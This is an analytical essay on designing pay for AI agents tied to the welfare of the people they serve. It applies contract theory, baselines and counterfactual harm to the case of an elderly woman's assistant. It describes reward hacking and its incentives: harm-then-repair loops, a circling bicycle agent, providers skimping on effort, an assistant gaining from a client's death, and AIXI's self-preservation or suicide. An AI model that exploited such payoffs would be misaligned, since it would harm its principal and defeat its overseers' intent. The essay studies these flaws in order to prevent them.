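# Paying AI agents by the welfare of the people they serve without rewarding harm

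## Principals, agents and pay that depends on a person's welfare

Economists call a person who hands over a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. A patient and her doctor are one example, and a person and the AI system that acts for her are a more recent one. The agent usually knows things the principal does not and may have different interests, so a good deal of economics and law concerns how to pay agents in a way that makes them serve their principals. One natural approach for AI agents is to pay them more the better the person's life goes, but this can also reward harm.

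Suppose an AI assistant manages medicine, money and appointments for a 78-year-old woman who lives alone. She is the principal, the assistant is the agent, and the company that builds it, runs it and collects the fees is the provider. The payoff is whatever the agent or the provider gains or loses depending on the outcome, such as a number in training, a larger budget or a sum in dollars. Reward is a narrower term for the number that a learning system's training increases. Welfare means how well the woman's life goes for her, rather than for her children or her insurer. Welfare can't be measured directly, so any actual payoff depends on a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for welfare, such as a blood pressure reading or a satisfaction rating.

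### Hidden effort and the linear contract

Suppose she pays the provider a flat monthly fee. Careful work costs the provider more, mostly for computing power. Checking a new prescription against everything she already takes, for example, uses more of it than a quick reply does. She cannot see how much checking the provider did, only how the month turned out, and a bad month may just be bad luck. The provider therefore has a reason to skimp, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a user asks for a summary of medical records and the provider's system can send the request to a cheap or an expensive model without the user knowing which.

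The standard remedy makes pay depend on the outcome, which she can see, instead of the effort, which she can't. Its simplest form is the linear contract:

payment = a + b × measured outcome

The agent receives the fixed part a whatever the outcome, and b sets how much each extra unit of outcome adds to the pay. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) works through an example with three levels of effort and three possible outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal.

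| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Expected worth to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| High | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

Under a flat fee (b = 0) the agent does nothing, since effort costs it something and brings in no more money. With a share b, it expects a from idling, a + 4b − 1 from moderate effort and a + 6b − 2 from high effort. Moderate effort becomes worthwhile at b = 1/4 and high effort at b = 1/2. With a = 0 and b = 1/2 the agent expects a payment of 3, spends 2 and keeps 1, while the principal keeps 3. The fixed part adds the same amount to every option, so it never changes which effort the agent prefers. It matters for whether the agent takes the job at all, and for who bears the loss when things go badly. (Dütting and colleagues leave it out of their own linear contract.)

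Setting b = 1 makes the agent care about the outcome exactly as much as the principal does. If a = −4, the agent in effect pays 4 for the job, chooses high effort and breaks even on average, and the principal collects the whole surplus of 4. But one time in six the outcome is worth only 1, and then the agent owes 3. Contract theorists usually exclude such arrangements by assuming limited liability, meaning that the principal can pay the agent but cannot make it pay for losses.

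Nonlinear contracts can do better than linear ones. For the numbers in the table, the best contract pays 3 when the outcome is worth 7 and nothing otherwise, which leaves the principal with 3.5, compared with 3 under the best linear contract. To find it, though, she must know the exact probabilities and costs, and Dütting and colleagues point out that optimal contracts sometimes pay less for a better outcome. That is a serious flaw when the outcome is a person's welfare, because over some range the agent would gain by leaving the person worse off. A linear contract with positive b always pays more for a higher measured outcome. Linear contracts also give the best guaranteed result when the principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent, according to a line of work that the survey describes and that the economist Gabriel Carroll began. Anyone who relies on a capable AI system is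 in roughly that position.

All of this assumes that the principal can observe what the outcome was worth to her, but often she has to pay to find out. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues on the routing problem, with three older OpenAI models. Observing an answer's length was free, but checking its quality properly required a call to an expensive model. The best contract Saig and colleagues computed paid $0.03 for long answers without checking them, and $0.47 for short answers that passed a check. The user did 14% better than under the best contract based on length alone. The calculation assumes a router that maximises profit, so it is evidence about contract design, not about how AI systems respond to money. A person's welfare is also far harder to check than a summary of medical records.

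### Where a payoff enters an AI agent

For an AI agent there are three separate places where a payoff can come in, and different people may control them.

One is training. In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function that assigns a value to each situation and action, and the training process adjusts the system until it tends to score highly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, treat this function as the counterpart of a contract, and call an AI system misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. A complete contract would specify the right payment for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because their drafters cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Reward functions have gaps for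 much the same reasons. But an employee keeps collecting a salary, whereas the reward usually stops when training ends, leaving the behaviour it produced.

Once an agent is at work, it needs resources and permissions, including computing time and often money and access to accounts. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen discuss ways to divide a budget among several agents working on one project, such as by how much more spending would improve the quality of each task. A budget becomes a payoff, rather than only a tool, when its size depends on results, as when an assistant that has kept the woman's bills in order for six months gets authority to move larger sums. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that, for economists, giving someone property rights is another way to set a reward, since the owner keeps what the asset yields. Permission to make decisions on her behalf works similarly if it lets the agent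 raise its later payoffs.

AI providers mostly charge by the token (a fragment of text) or by subscription. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen observe that a price per token can reward wordiness, and that a subscription can reward work that costs the provider little, since the fee stays the same either way. Under outcome-based pricing, the commercial version of the contracts above, the customer pays only when the AI achieves a defined result. Such pricing is still uncommon in 2026. Mondaq's *Outcome-Based Software Pricing* sorted 65 software companies by who bears the loss when the product fails to deliver. The customer bears it at 53 of them, the two sides share it at 8, and the vendor bears it at 4, all of which sell customer service, where it is clear whether a ticket has been closed. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey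 in which 23% of AI builders used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. That share may be higher than Mondaq's because the survey used a looser test, whereas Mondaq counted only full adoption. OpenAI now offers outcome-based pricing to some major customers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, though PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026) attributes that report to a single unnamed source.

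The seller usually decides what counts as a result. TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes* reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, bills only for the cases its AI resolves, but uses a second model of its own to determine whether they are resolved. HubSpot charges if the customer has not escalated the case to a human within 72 hours, according to TechTarget's *Customer service AI pricing just turned into the biggest shell game*. A case would seem to pass that test even if the customer gave up. The seller's incentive to resolve cases also depends on its costs. According to Rike and Buchanan, Intercom charged $0.99 per resolved case when it expected each one to cost $1.21. It expected to lose money on each case it resolved, so its only reason to want more of them was the hope that costs would fall later.

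The nearest thing so far to paying by a person's welfare is a trial in American public health insurance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began the voluntary ten-year trial, called ACCESS, in July 2026. It pays organisations for technology-supported care of chronic conditions, which may include managing medication. *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments* (Sutton and Shiff, 2025) explains that the trial rewards health outcomes instead of required activities. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the maximum payment at $180 to $420 per patient in the first year, depending on the condition. CMS withholds half of its own share until the year ends. An organisation qualifies for full payment if at least half of its patients complete the year and meet all their required targets. A patient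 can meet a target by improving on her own starting point, for example by lowering her systolic blood pressure from 160 to 145. In an example from the actuarial firm Milliman, an organisation where only 30% of patients succeed earns 30/50, or 60%, of the full amount. Payment stops rising once half of the patients succeed, so an organisation already at 50% earns nothing more from Medicare by helping the rest. CMS will extend the trial to lung disease, substance use disorder and tobacco cessation in 2027, according to *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026).

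Medicare is also testing a nearly opposite payment scheme. In its WISeR model, private companies in six states use AI to review requests for services at risk of fraud or misuse. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* notes that the companies can receive a share of the savings from the services denied, and according to Katten's *CMS Releases FAQ Discussing New WISeR Model*, they are paid only a percentage of savings. They act for Medicare, so the patient is not their principal. Many denials may be harmless, and some may spare the patient a useless procedure, but harmful denials save money too. Her protection therefore depends on the clinician who must review every potential denial and on CMS's audits.

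The incentives created by training, resources and revenue can conflict within a single product. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse at complex engineering tasks. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report that its creator, Boris Cherny, traced the decline to two design changes. The model now decided for itself how long to think, and a new effort setting defaulted to a middle level. Training had presumably rewarded code that works, but the effort setting limited the computation that producing such code sometimes needs. Subscribers pay the same however long the model thinks, so shorter thinking leaves the provider with more profit. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen take the episode as preliminary evidence that AI agents behave as if they maximised money. That seems too strong, because the changes also aimed at faster answers, which users want, and would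 have cut revenue if users had paid per token. The company, not the model, also chose the default. Still, the case shows that a well-designed training reward does not guarantee good service if the budget and the business model favour something else.

### What counts as welfare

Philosophers commonly sort accounts of welfare into three families, and each suggests a different thing to measure. If welfare is a matter of experience, the woman's life goes well to the extent that it feels good to her, and one would measure her mood. If it consists in satisfied desires, her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, including things she may never experience, such as her savings reaching her granddaughter. One would then ask what she wants and check whether it happened. On the objective account, some things are good for her whether or not she enjoys or wants them, typically including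 health, friendship and control of her own affairs, and one would check which of them she has. These measures can conflict in ordinary decisions. Suppose she wants to stay in her own house but is lonely there, and would be safer and more cheerful in a care home. An assistant rewarded according to her mood has a reason to press for the move, while one rewarded for satisfying her desires has a reason to help her stay. If the reward depends on a list of objective goods, the assistant could have a reason to do either, depending on how the list's author weighed safety against independence.

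Actual schemes tend to mix these accounts of welfare implicitly. In ACCESS, the depression and pain scores measure how patients feel, while blood pressure measures an objective good, or at least a means to one. CMS also requires a one-question form on which patients with depression, anxiety or chronic pain rate how much better or worse they have become since treatment began. This is perhaps the measure closest to patients' own judgement of their welfare, but the organisation only has to submit the form to meet the payment requirement, whatever the patient answers.

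### The assistant's payoff

Suppose the assistant's payoff is a + bs and rises with s, a monthly score from −5 to 5 for the welfare of the person it serves. A positive score means the month was good for her overall, a negative score means it was bad, and zero means it was neither. In the simplest version, a = 0 and b = 1, so the payoff is the score itself. A training reward can be negative, but a fee is harder to take below zero. If a provider with limited liability is paid $10 a point, it needs a fixed part of at least $50 a month, because otherwise the worst scores would leave it owing her money. Suppose also that the training reward, the assistant's budget and the provider's fee all depend on this one score, so that they cannot conflict as they did in Claude Code.

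She still faces four dangers. The first is death, which ends her monthly scores and may leave the agent better paid, depending on how the payoff treats the months that follow. The second is a loss of privacy, because the score requires data, and more data about her sleep, spending and conversations may make the payoff higher or surer. The third is a loss of agency, in the everyday sense of her ability to form her own aims and act on them, because an assistant might raise the score by changing what she wants or by making her decisions for her. The fourth is that the score may be faulty and rise while her life gets no better. This risk grows once someone optimises the score, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

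## Paying only for improvement the agent causes

If the assistant's payoff is the woman's monthly score, it earns a high payoff whenever she does well, even if its work contributed nothing, because she may have been thriving before it arrived. Paying only for what the assistant adds requires comparing her score with a baseline, usually the score she would have had without the assistant, and deciding how closely the payoff should follow the difference.

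### Two conditions on the payoff

Let W(x) be her expected welfare if the agent takes action x, and let P(x) be the agent's expected payoff. An action here can be a whole course of conduct. W₀ and P₀ are the baseline values of the two. A payoff is improvement-only if, for every action x,

P(x) > P₀ only if W(x) > W₀

In words, the agent cannot do better than its baseline unless she does better than hers. A payoff is welfare-ordered if, for any two actions x and y,

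P(x) > P(y) exactly when W(x) > W(y)

The agent then always earns more for the action that is better for her, and earns the same for equally good actions. When the baseline is something the agent could do, such as nothing at all, every welfare-ordered payoff is also improvement-only, because y can be the baseline.

The converse fails. Suppose she would score 1 without help. Sorting out her prescriptions would raise her score to 4, and ordering her groceries would raise it to 2. The provider has time for only one of these. It would earn $10 for the prescriptions and $30 for the groceries, because the grocery shop pays a commission. This payoff is improvement-only, since both paid actions leave her better off than no help would. But the provider earns more from the groceries, which help her less.

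The improvement-only condition also permits a payoff of zero for every score of 1 or less, so letting her score fall to −3 wouldn't reduce the agent's payoff. If neglecting her saves even a few cents of computing, the provider then profits from harming her. Both conditions therefore have to apply to what the provider keeps after its costs, which is a demanding requirement. Take the three effort levels from the earlier contract example and give the agent a share of 0.3. High effort brings in 1.8 and costs 2, while moderate effort brings in 1.2 and costs 1, so the agent chooses moderate effort although high effort is worth more to the principal. The agent's net payoff isn't welfare-ordered even though the payment is. Many real contracts will have this problem, so it seems sensible to treat the welfare-ordered condition as an ideal and the improvement-only condition as the minimum.

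### Why paying for the level of welfare favours easy clients

While the assistant has only one client, the baseline hardly affects how it treats her. Paying $10 for each point of her score and paying $10 for each point above her baseline differ by a fixed sum that the assistant's effort cannot change. The baseline matters once the provider can choose whom to serve. Suppose the provider has one place and two applicants.

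| Client | Score without help | Score with help | Pay at $10 per point of score | Pay at $10 per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4.5 | $45 | $5 |
| B | −2 | 2 | $20 | $40 |

A provider paid for the treated outcome, meaning the final score of the client it serves, takes A, and the two people end up at 4.5 and −2, a total of 2.5. A provider paid for the gain takes B, and they end up at 4 and 2, a total of 6. Paying for the final score can even reward making someone worse off. A third applicant who would score 4.9 alone, but 4.7 with an assistant pestering her, would bring in $47, more than either A or B.

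Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, analyse the same problem with hospitals as the agents and a regulator as the payer. They cite a 2003 study by Dranove and others on New York's decision to publish death rates after surgery. Hospitals could improve their figures by treating healthier patients, and severely ill patients fared much worse.

In the model, each patient has two possible outcomes, one with treatment and one without. The hospital knows the expected value of both for every type of patient, and decides whom to treat. The payer commits in advance to a formula for rewarding the hospital. It then sees each patient's type, who received treatment and how the treated patients fared. The value of a treatment policy is the average gain in welfare compared with treating nobody. Regret is how far that value falls short of the best feasible policy's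 value. Wang and colleagues compare three formulas.

| The payer rewards | A hospital free to choose treats | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome of treated patients | Only the type with the best outcome under treatment | Can be arbitrarily large |
| Average gain of treated patients | Only the type that gains most | At most the whole achievable gain |
| Total gain of treated patients | Everyone who benefits | Zero |

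Paying the hospital by its average treated outcome has two faults. First, the average doesn't account for what would have happened without treatment, so the hospital may treat people whom treatment harms, and there is no limit to how bad that can be. Subtracting the estimated untreated outcome fixes this, and the hospital can then do no worse than treating nobody. Second, even after the subtraction, helping people who gain only a little can lower the average and so reduce the hospital's pay. If the provider above had room for both clients, serving both would lower its average gain from 4 to 2.25, so it would turn A away and leave the place empty. Paying by total gain avoids this, because serving both raises the total from 4 to 4.5.

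Wang and colleagues tried the formulas on records of 300 horses with colic, some of which had surgery, and of 7,264 stroke patients from a trial of the blood thinner heparin. They fitted statistical models to the records and treated the predictions as the truth, so the results illustrate the theory but are weak evidence about colic or strokes. Rewarding the total gain produced an average gain of 0.148 for the horses, on a scale where death counts as −1 and survival as 1. Rewarding the average gain produced 0.008, and rewarding the average treated outcome produced almost nothing.

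The zero-regret result requires the payer to know as much about each patient as the hospital does. Suppose the provider is choosing between two clients who look identical on paper, and the payer estimates that either would score 1 without help. The provider knows that C has a devoted daughter next door and would score 3 without help, while D has nobody and would score −1. Help would bring C to 3.2 and D to 2.5. If the payer pays $10 for each point above its estimate, the provider earns $22 for C and $15 for D. It therefore takes C, who gains 0.2 points, over D, who would gain 3.5.

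Wang and colleagues show that the regret from such private knowledge is at most 2γ, where γ is the average size of the payer's error about the untreated outcome. The payment for any policy misstates its true value by at most γ, so a comparison of two policies can be wrong by at most 2γ. Wang and colleagues also construct cases where the regret comes arbitrarily close to γ, so the bound cannot be lowered below γ. For C and D, γ is 2 and the regret is 1.65 per client, which is well under the limit of 4 but nearly all of the available gain.

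More data about each client doesn't always help the payer. In the stroke data, a payer who knew nothing about individual patients induced a policy slightly worse than giving nobody heparin. Knowing the patients' age and sex made the policy even worse. Regret fell a good deal once the payer accounted for the most informative features, and fewer than half of the features were enough. Where feasible, assigning clients to providers at random is a simpler remedy because providers can't choose their clients, though the payer would then have to stop them from discouraging the clients they don't want.

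### What to compare with

So far the baseline has been the client's score without help, but other baselines are possible. Suppose the woman scores 1 when the assistant arrives. Without any help she would decline to −1 within a year, and with a weekly visit from a nurse she would be at 0.5. With the assistant she ends the year at 0. That is one point worse than her starting state, one point better than inaction, and half a point worse than the best alternative service, the nurse's visits.

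The starting state is the easiest baseline to observe, and ACCESS, the Medicare trial, uses it when a patient qualifies by improving on her first reading. But paying for change from the starting state rewards the agent for recoveries that would have happened anyway and penalizes it for declines that nobody could have prevented. A provider paid this way would again prefer easy clients, such as patients just home from a hip operation, to 78-year-olds in slow decline.

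AI researchers have faced a related choice of baseline while trying to stop agents from causing unwanted side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that lose reward when the world departs from a baseline. In one of its small simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. An agent whose baseline is the starting state knocks the sushi off the belt to stop anyone eating it, because eating it would be an irreversible change. In another world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. If the baseline is inaction, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing.

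These are penalties for change, so they don't carry over directly to a payoff that rewards a rise in welfare. An assistant that obstructs a house move she has chosen is still a plausible counterpart to the sushi case. The vase corresponds to a provider that collects a one-off bonus for her recovery and then has no further stake in it.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid both behaviours with a stepwise baseline, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing instead. Paying on this basis would be risky. Suppose the woman would have scored 1 if the assistant had never come. After a year of leaving everything to it, she scores 2, but would drop to −2 if it stopped today. Under the stepwise comparison, the assistant would get credit for 4 points when it has added only 1, and the credit would grow as she lost the ability to manage alone.

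For the payoff to reflect what the agent causes, the baseline should be what would have happened without the agent. That means a nurse's help if the person being served would otherwise have hired one, and no help if no nurse was available. The agent must also be unable to change the baseline, for instance by hiding the nurse's leaflet. It is probably safest to fix the baseline when the contract begins, using records of people the agent has never served.

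### Harm followed by repair

A payer may prefer to avoid estimating a baseline at all and to pay for changes from month to month. If her scores are s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T, and the agent gains b for each point of rise and loses b for each point of fall, then its total pay is

b(s₁ − s₀) + b(s₂ − s₁) + … + b(s_T − s_{T−1}) = b(s_T − s₀)

All the intermediate scores cancel, leaving final minus initial welfare. If the agent lets her fall from 3 to 0 and then restores her to 3, it loses 3b and earns 3b, for a net gain of zero. If the payer rewards rises and ignores falls, the same fall and recovery earns the agent 3b, or $30 at $10 a point, and the agent can repeat it.

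Designers of reinforcement learning systems have run into this loop. In one well-known case, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal received a bonus for progress towards it, and learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to bonuses that don't equal the change in some function of the state. According to the paper, a bonus that does equal such a change leaves the best behaviour unchanged, while any other kind may alter it unless one assumes more about the task. The theorem assumes that the original reward is right, so a bonus of this kind avoids creating profitable loops but doesn't correct a bad reward.

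Symmetric pay for changes imposes no net penalty for harm that is later reversed. The woman who fell to 0 had a miserable month, but the agent lost nothing overall because it earned the penalty back when she recovered. If neglecting her that month saved money, the provider came out ahead. Paying each month for her score minus that month's baseline fixes this. With a baseline of 3 and scores of 3, 0 and 3, the agent loses $30 for the bad month and doesn't get it back when she recovers.

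### Limited liability, bonds and deferred pay

All of these schemes sometimes require the agent's pay to go below zero, but under limited liability a fee can't be negative. Symmetric pay for changes then turns back into a bonus for rises, because the provider receives $0 instead of −$30 in the month her welfare falls, and $30 in the month it recovers.

Limited liability also rewards gambling. Suppose the person served would score 1 without help, and a drastic intervention has an equal chance of raising her score to 5 or lowering it to −5. Her expected score with the intervention is 0, one point below the baseline. If the provider earns $10 per point gained and owes nothing for losses, its expected payment is $20. This breaks the improvement-only condition even though the payer has measured her welfare and the baseline perfectly.

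A fixed monthly fee can cover the losses, but monthly changes can range from −10 to 10 points, so at $10 a point the fee would have to be $100, and she would pay it even in months when nothing changed. A bond may be cheaper for her. The provider deposits money with a third party, which deducts from it when she does worse than the baseline. With a $60 bond, the provider either gains $40 or loses $60 from the drastic intervention, so it expects to lose $10, matching her expected loss of one point.

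Escrow does something similar without requiring money in advance. A third party holds part of each month's fee, and the provider forfeits that money if she later declines. CMS uses a version of this when it withholds half of its share until the end of the year. But the held sum starts at zero, so she has the least protection in the first months, when the assistant is also least familiar with her.

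Deferred pay adds up the gains and losses over a year and applies the zero limit only to the total. A harmful month then reduces what the provider earns from the good ones, and harm followed by repair no longer pays as long as the year's total stays positive. But a provider whose total is far below zero by November has no more pay to lose and may start to gamble. Hedge funds often charge a performance fee only when the fund passes its previous peak. Under that rule, the provider would earn nothing for bringing her score back from 0 to 3, but it would also have little reason to help her recover from a stroke it didn't cause.

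None of these arrangements covers a loss larger than the sum at stake. Bonds and delays also tie up the provider's money, which will tend to raise prices and favour large companies. The sums are manageable for a small monthly service, but an assistant that can sell her house could cause a loss far larger than any bond its provider would be likely to post.

### Counterfactual harm

If an agent is paid for expected gains, a harm to one person is cancelled by an equal benefit to another, or by an equal chance of benefit to the same person. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that AI systems should be able to distinguish harms from benefits. They imagine a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both give an 80% chance of survival, but treatment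 1 never kills anyone who would have lived untreated.

Their definition of harm compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action, here no treatment:

harm = expected value of max(0, U_default − U_actual), given what actually happened

U is the person's utility, which corresponds to welfare. Benefit is the same formula with the two terms swapped, and the expected gain over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. If utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm. Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the people it kills would have recovered anyway. Both treatments have an expected gain of 0.3, so an agent paid for expected gain earns the same for either and has no reason to prefer one.

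Richens and colleagues propose subtracting an extra penalty of λ times the harm, which makes the agent's payoff relative to the default benefit − (1 + λ) × harm. For positive λ this is always improvement-only, because the agent gains only if benefit exceeds harm. It is deliberately not welfare-ordered. With λ = 1, a treatment with a benefit of 0.5 and a harm of 0.1 scores 0.3, lower than one with a benefit of 0.35 and no harm, although the person expects to gain more from the first.

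A model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, illustrates the effect. The dose with the largest expected effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg, and accepting a 2% smaller effect could avoid 90% of the expected harm. In another example, an assistant manages $80 that Alice has put into the stock market, with an expected return of $100. It can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. One that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, and if it is cautious enough it reduces or cancels her investment. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers her expected return.

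An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The main theoretical result is about objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, which would include every payoff discussed so far. Under mild assumptions, for every such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes can make a system that maximises it choose a strictly harmful action, even if the system retrains in the new conditions. An objective with the harm penalty never has this problem.

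The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because an agent whose payoff equals a patient's welfare wouldn't lower her expected welfare. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful, but a patient choosing for herself has an 80% chance of survival with either treatment and might reasonably be indifferent between them.

Philosophers also dispute whether comparison with a default captures harm at all. Suppose the assistant steals $500 from the woman an hour before a scammer would have taken it. She would have lost the money anyway, so by this comparison the theft did her no harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a version of this problem, known as pre-emption, by the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. They solve it by holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill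 him and asking what would have happened without the heart attack. Richens and colleagues instead block the effect that one cause has on the other and count only the direct effect. Under either method, the assistant's theft would count as harm.

A definition of harm must also settle when failing to benefit someone counts as harming them. If Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he might have given to Robin, Robin is worse off than he would have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues add a default level of utility and count an outcome as harm only if it falls below that level. By this definition, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in much of Europe. Richens and colleagues get similar verdicts by changing the default action. In their account, a shop assistant who withholds clubs that Bob has already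 paid for harms Bob.

Each side has counterexamples to the other's account. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that the default here should be no treatment. In their own counterexample, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. A different sharpshooter would have killed him if the officer had tried. The account by Beckers and colleagues implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

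Both accounts require someone to choose the default, and neither offers a general rule for doing so. That choice affects what an agent is paid. If the woman's assistant never mentions a pension supplement that she could claim, it loses pay if the baseline is how she would fare with a competent adviser, but not if it is how she would fare with no adviser. Her contract can specify the baseline in advance without defining harm.

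### Estimating what would have happened

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the assistant in the same month. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that even unlimited data from randomised experiments generally cannot reveal what share of people a change has harmed. If half of a website's users click under the old design and half click under the new one, the new design may have affected nobody, or it may have made every clicker stop clicking and every non-clicker start. The data only limit the share harmed to a range. For the two treatments above, where 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive treated, Kallus's formula gives a range from 0 to 20%. A trial therefore can't distinguish treatment 1, which harms nobody, from treatment 2, which harms 10%. Any payoff with a separate penalty for harm would have to rely on assumptions about how the treatments work.

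Some statisticians conclude that such quantities shouldn't guide decisions. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) calls the approach "dangerously misguided" and recommends ordinary decision theory, which considers only the expected outcomes of each available treatment. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) separates counterfactual harm from interventionist harm, which occurs when a patient's expected utility, given what is known about her, is lower with treatment than without it. Randomised trials can measure interventionist harm. The paper also points out that the difficulty disappears if harms and benefits count equally, since the formula then needs only averages. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024), a reply to critics, argues that the two approaches lead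 to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

The improvement-only and welfare-ordered conditions refer to expected welfare, so they require only averages that a trial can provide. That seems a good reason to base payments on expected gains and to handle special aversions to harm separately, for example by asking the woman which risks she accepts.

Her own baseline is still an estimate from people who resemble her, and it may be badly wrong. If it is 2 points too low, at $10 a point she overpays the provider by $20 a month whatever the assistant does. The assistant still has the same incentive to look after her well, provided that it can't shift the estimate and that pay stays above its minimum of zero. Over many clients, errors in both directions should roughly cancel if the provider has to accept everyone who comes, but a provider that can choose its clients will look for people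 whose baselines are too low.

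## How an agent can gain from the principal's death

Few reward schemes mention death at all, so designers often settle by accident whether an agent gains when the person it serves dies.

### Sums that stop at death

Suppose the 78-year-old woman falls ill, and her assistant expects her to score −2 in each of the next 24 months. The assistant's payoff is the sum of her scores, so it expects −48 if she lives and 0 if she dies tomorrow. It is therefore 48 points better off if she dies, and it might be able to cause her death merely by failing to mention a dangerous drug interaction.

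The score measures only how each month went, so it counts 24 bad months as worse than none. She may still want to live through them, because people put up with bad months for the sake of later ones, or to see a grandchild married. The payoff would be correct if she would rather not live through any month that is bad overall, but even if she would rather die, that decision is hers to make.

Adding a constant c to every score seems to change nothing except the units. Over T months the total becomes

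(s₁ + c) + … + (s_T + c) = (s₁ + … + s_T) + cT

If T is fixed, the extra cT is the same whatever the agent does, which is why the fixed part of the linear contract never affected which effort the agent preferred. But if the agent can affect how long she lives, cT is a payment of c for each month she stays alive. With c = 5, the scores run from 0 to 10, the 24 months are worth 72, and death is still worth 0, so the agent now does better if she lives, as it does for any c above 2.

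The same applies to payment in money. A provider that earns $10 per point of welfare plus a fixed $50 a month receives $30 for a month at −2, or $720 over the two years, and loses all of it if she dies. But if serving her costs $40 a month, the provider loses $10 a month, so her death would save it $240 over the two years.

A short planning horizon can produce the same result even when her future is good. Suppose an operation would give her six months at −3 a month and then five years at 2 a month, a total of 102. An agent that counts only the next 12 months calculates −18 + 12 = −6, and again prefers 0.

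*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a formal version of this for an agent's own death. The paper studies AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment, and defines death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards. It shows that for an agent that maximises total reward, dying is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0, even though no one specified that reward.

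Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that means certain, immediate death, as long as some other action is worth more than 0. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. Designers can prevent this by giving death an explicit reward that shifts with the others.

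The same arithmetic applies to a principal's death, and to smaller risks of death. For the woman at −2, raising her risk of dying by one percentage point adds 0.48 points to the agent's expected reward. An agent's own death ends its rewards automatically, but after a principal's death the agent is still running, and someone has to decide what it earns next. If it moves to a new client who scores 3, it gains from the death of anyone who scores less than 3, so keeping every score positive doesn't remove the incentive.

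Martin and colleagues show that AIXI becomes increasingly confident that its environment is safe, because it only observes histories in which it survived. An assistant, by contrast, can study records of other people's deaths, so it could learn fairly accurately what kills people.

### Averages over survivors

Now suppose the provider serves two people, who score 8 and 2 on the scale from 0 to 10, and its payoff is the average score of its living clients. If the second person dies, the payoff rises from 5 to 8, although nobody is better off and the total score has fallen from 10 to 8.

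If n people have an average score of m and one who scores s dies, the average changes by (m − s)/(n − 1), so the death of anyone below the average raises it. With 100 clients averaging 5, losing a person who scores 2 adds only about 0.03, but an agent could gain in this way from every client below the average. Adding a constant to every score doesn't remove this incentive, because the average changes by the same amount as each score. Wang and colleagues found that hospitals paid by the average outcome could gain by declining to treat people, whereas here death removes people who are already clients.

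Averaging one person's monthly scores has the same fault. If she scores 7 for one year and 3 for the next, her average is 5, but if she dies at the end of the first year, it is 7.

To remedy this, the designer can fix the list of people at the start and give the dead a score, but must then decide how death compares with a bad month. If death counts as 0 on the scale from 0 to 10, the two clients' average falls from 5 to 4 when the second one dies. On the original scale from −5 to 5, the same two people score 3 and −3, so counting the second one's death as 0 raises their average from 0 to 1.5.

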